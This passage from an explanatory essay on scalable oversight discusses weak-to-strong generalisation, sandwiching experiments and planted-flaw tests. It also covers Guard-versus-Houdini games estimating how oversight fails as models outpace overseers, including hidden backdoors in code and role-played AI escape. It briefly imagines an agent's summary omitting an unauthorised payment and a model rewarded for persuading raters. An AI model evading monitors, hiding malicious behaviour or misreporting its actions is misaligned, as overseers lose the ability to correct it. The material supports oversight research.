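Critics, debates and subtasks are all meant to improve human verdicts on hard cases. Developers could instead collect human labels only where people are reliable, and hope that the model generalises correctly to the rest.

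OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalisation tests a version of this idea, with a small model in place of the human. The small model first learns a task from correct labels. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a much larger model trains on those labels. The researchers compare the larger model with the small one and with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels.

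Like the reward model in RLTHF, a student can avoid its teacher's scattered mistakes but tends to learn the consistent ones. It is more likely to outperform the teacher if it has already learned the task in earlier training.

Leike reports clear gains on a range of language tasks, with models whose training compute differed by up to four orders of magnitude. On reward modelling, which matters most for RLHF, the larger model was barely better than its teacher. Leike takes this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF won't scale once models are more capable than their raters. He also warns that human mistakes may be easier or harder for a student to ignore than a small model's, and this experiment can't show which.

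Easy-to-hard generalisation uses correct labels, but only for easier cases. For example, people might label short programs, and the reward model would then score programs that nobody could fully review. On easy cases, correct answers are also the ones that look correct to a careful person, so a reward model could fit the labels perfectly by learning to reward either what is correct or what looks correct. These two rules would diverge only on the harder cases, where nobody can supply a reliable label.

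Two earlier results are reasons for caution about this kind of generalisation, although neither experiment was designed to test it. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was overconfident on hard problems, and Ye and Benton's graders became less reliable on later outputs when they had learned only from early ones. A developer can test the generalisation directly in mathematics by training a reward model on easy problems and checking it against the hidden answers to hard ones, but success there wouldn't guarantee success on research plans.

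This approach also conflicts with ordinary escalation, which sends people the cases that are hardest for the judge. If people's answers to those cases are unreliable, their labels would be more useful on the hardest cases they can still judge well. To find those cases, a developer has to measure both the judge's confidence and human accuracy at different levels of difficulty.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to test these methods before people depend on them. Researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers with the model's help but not the experts'. At the end, the researchers use experts or an answer key to check how well the non-experts did. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more advanced model, except that someone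 else can catch their mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, in which people chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other answered questions about a story that takes at least 15 minutes to read, with five minutes for each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
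|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, though Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that deference to the model explains some of the gain. The experiment was also small. Each group had five participants and 100 questions per condition, and the researchers excluded one person from each group for doing too well without help. Those people knew more than the model, so including them would have violated the sandwiching design, but it would also have made the model's help look less valuable. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody could provide for a model that had surpassed all experts.

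The participants' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. On 84 of the exam questions, the pooled answers reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of them were right. Without an answer key, people using this method would have no way to tell the 16 or so wrong answers from the right ones.

Sandwiching can show that a method fails, but not that a successful method will keep working beyond the best experts. Non-experts may succeed because today's models contradict themselves when they are wrong, and a more capable model might defend a wrong answer consistently. If the experts share a mistake with the model, the test counts it as correct. The model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment also had no incentive to mislead anyone.

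Leike recommends testing with planted flaws on tasks where nobody can supply better labels. A developer doesn't need to know how good a research plan is to know that a deliberately damaged copy is probably worse. If reviewers with a critic recognise the damaged copy more often than reviewers without one, the critic helps. But the test covers only flaws that somebody has thought of, and it is hard to make them look natural. A developer can go further and train a model to introduce flaws that are as serious and as hard to notice as possible.

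### Oversight and the capability gap

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen model pulls ahead. They used games between a "Guard", which tries to maintain oversight, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it. Language models played both roles. Each model received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini on the Elo scale, best known from chess. With ratings $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

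$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then related these ratings to general capability $g$, for which they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena. They assume that skill in a game is flat at first, rises in a straight line once a model is capable enough to play, and levels off when more capability no longer helps. Between those two points,

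$$E(g) = E_1 + \alpha\,(g-g_1)$$

where $g_1$ is the capability at which skill starts to rise and $\alpha$ is how much each point of general capability adds. Oversight becomes easier with better models if $\alpha$ is larger for Guards than for Houdinis. This was the case in debate, but inserting hidden malicious behaviour into code showed the opposite pattern. Stronger attackers there weren't better at hiding the malicious part. They won more often because more of their altered programs worked.

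A developer could also use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and each point of general capability adds one point to either role. If the Houdini is 400 points more capable, their game ratings are equal, and the Guard wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each step has a gap of 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With three intermediate models, the overall success rate drops to 52% because more steps can fail. If the Guard starts without an advantage, a single step has the highest success rate, 9%.

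The table gives the estimates for a gap of 400 points in general capability, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

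Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Its 51.7% is barely better than chance.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the straight lines continue beyond the models tested, and that Chatbot Arena, which records which answers users prefer, measures general capability. The calculation for a chain also multiplies the success rates of its steps as if they were independent, but if every model in the chain has the same blind spot, one failure makes the others more likely. The researchers prompted the models to deceive, and a model that had learned deception in training might behave differently. The estimates are most useful for comparing designs and shouldn't be read as forecasts of how often real oversight would fail.

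No people played these games, but the model's implication for human oversight is uncomfortable, because people's ability stays roughly the same while new models become more capable. In a chain of overseers, people could directly supervise only the first model, and the rest of the chain would depend on models checking each other.

### Authority over values

The argument so far concerns factual questions. If a model and a doctor disagree about how often a drug causes nausea, a study can show which of them is right. If they disagree about whether a patient should accept the nausea for a few more months of life, the patient's priorities help determine the right answer, and more medical knowledge doesn't give the model authority over that choice. This is a reason to keep asking people even when AI is better on every factual question. In the cost rule, the person's chance of being right is close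 to 1 if the developer asks the person whose values count.

A rater's quick choice may be a poor record of that person's values. Wen and colleagues similarly distinguish what a developer wants to reward, which they would establish with experts who have no time limit, from the ratings that developers usually collect from individuals in a hurry. Google DeepMind's standard for amplified oversight is likewise an informed and considered judgement. A model might predict such a judgement better than a rater can express it in one minute.

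The RLTHF experiments offer a little support, since a reward model's corrected labels produced better policies than the annotators' original choices. But a language model judged those policies, so the result may partly reflect preferences that language models share.

A better test would collect considered judgements directly. A developer could give a panel several hours, the relevant evidence and a chance to discuss 400 difficult cases. Suppose hurried raters agree with the panel on 75% of them and a model agrees on 85%. The model would then be the better source of routine labels. But the panel's judgements would still be the standard, and the developer should escalate doubtful cases to a similar panel rather than to hurried raters.

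A model that accurately predicts people's judgements may still lack the authority to decide for them. An opinion poll can predict an election, but only the vote gives the winner the right to govern. On a new question, people may not yet have a view to predict, and the view they form may depend on which arguments they hear first. If a model chooses those arguments and training rewards it for the panel's approval, it again has an incentive to persuade.

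Many questions combine facts and values. Leike gives the example of whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. An AI may be better at working out what happened, while people should decide what counts as harm. But people can't object to harm if they don't know the relevant facts. If the AI's summary includes a completed payment but omits that the money went to an unauthorised account, the reviewer will probably find no harm.
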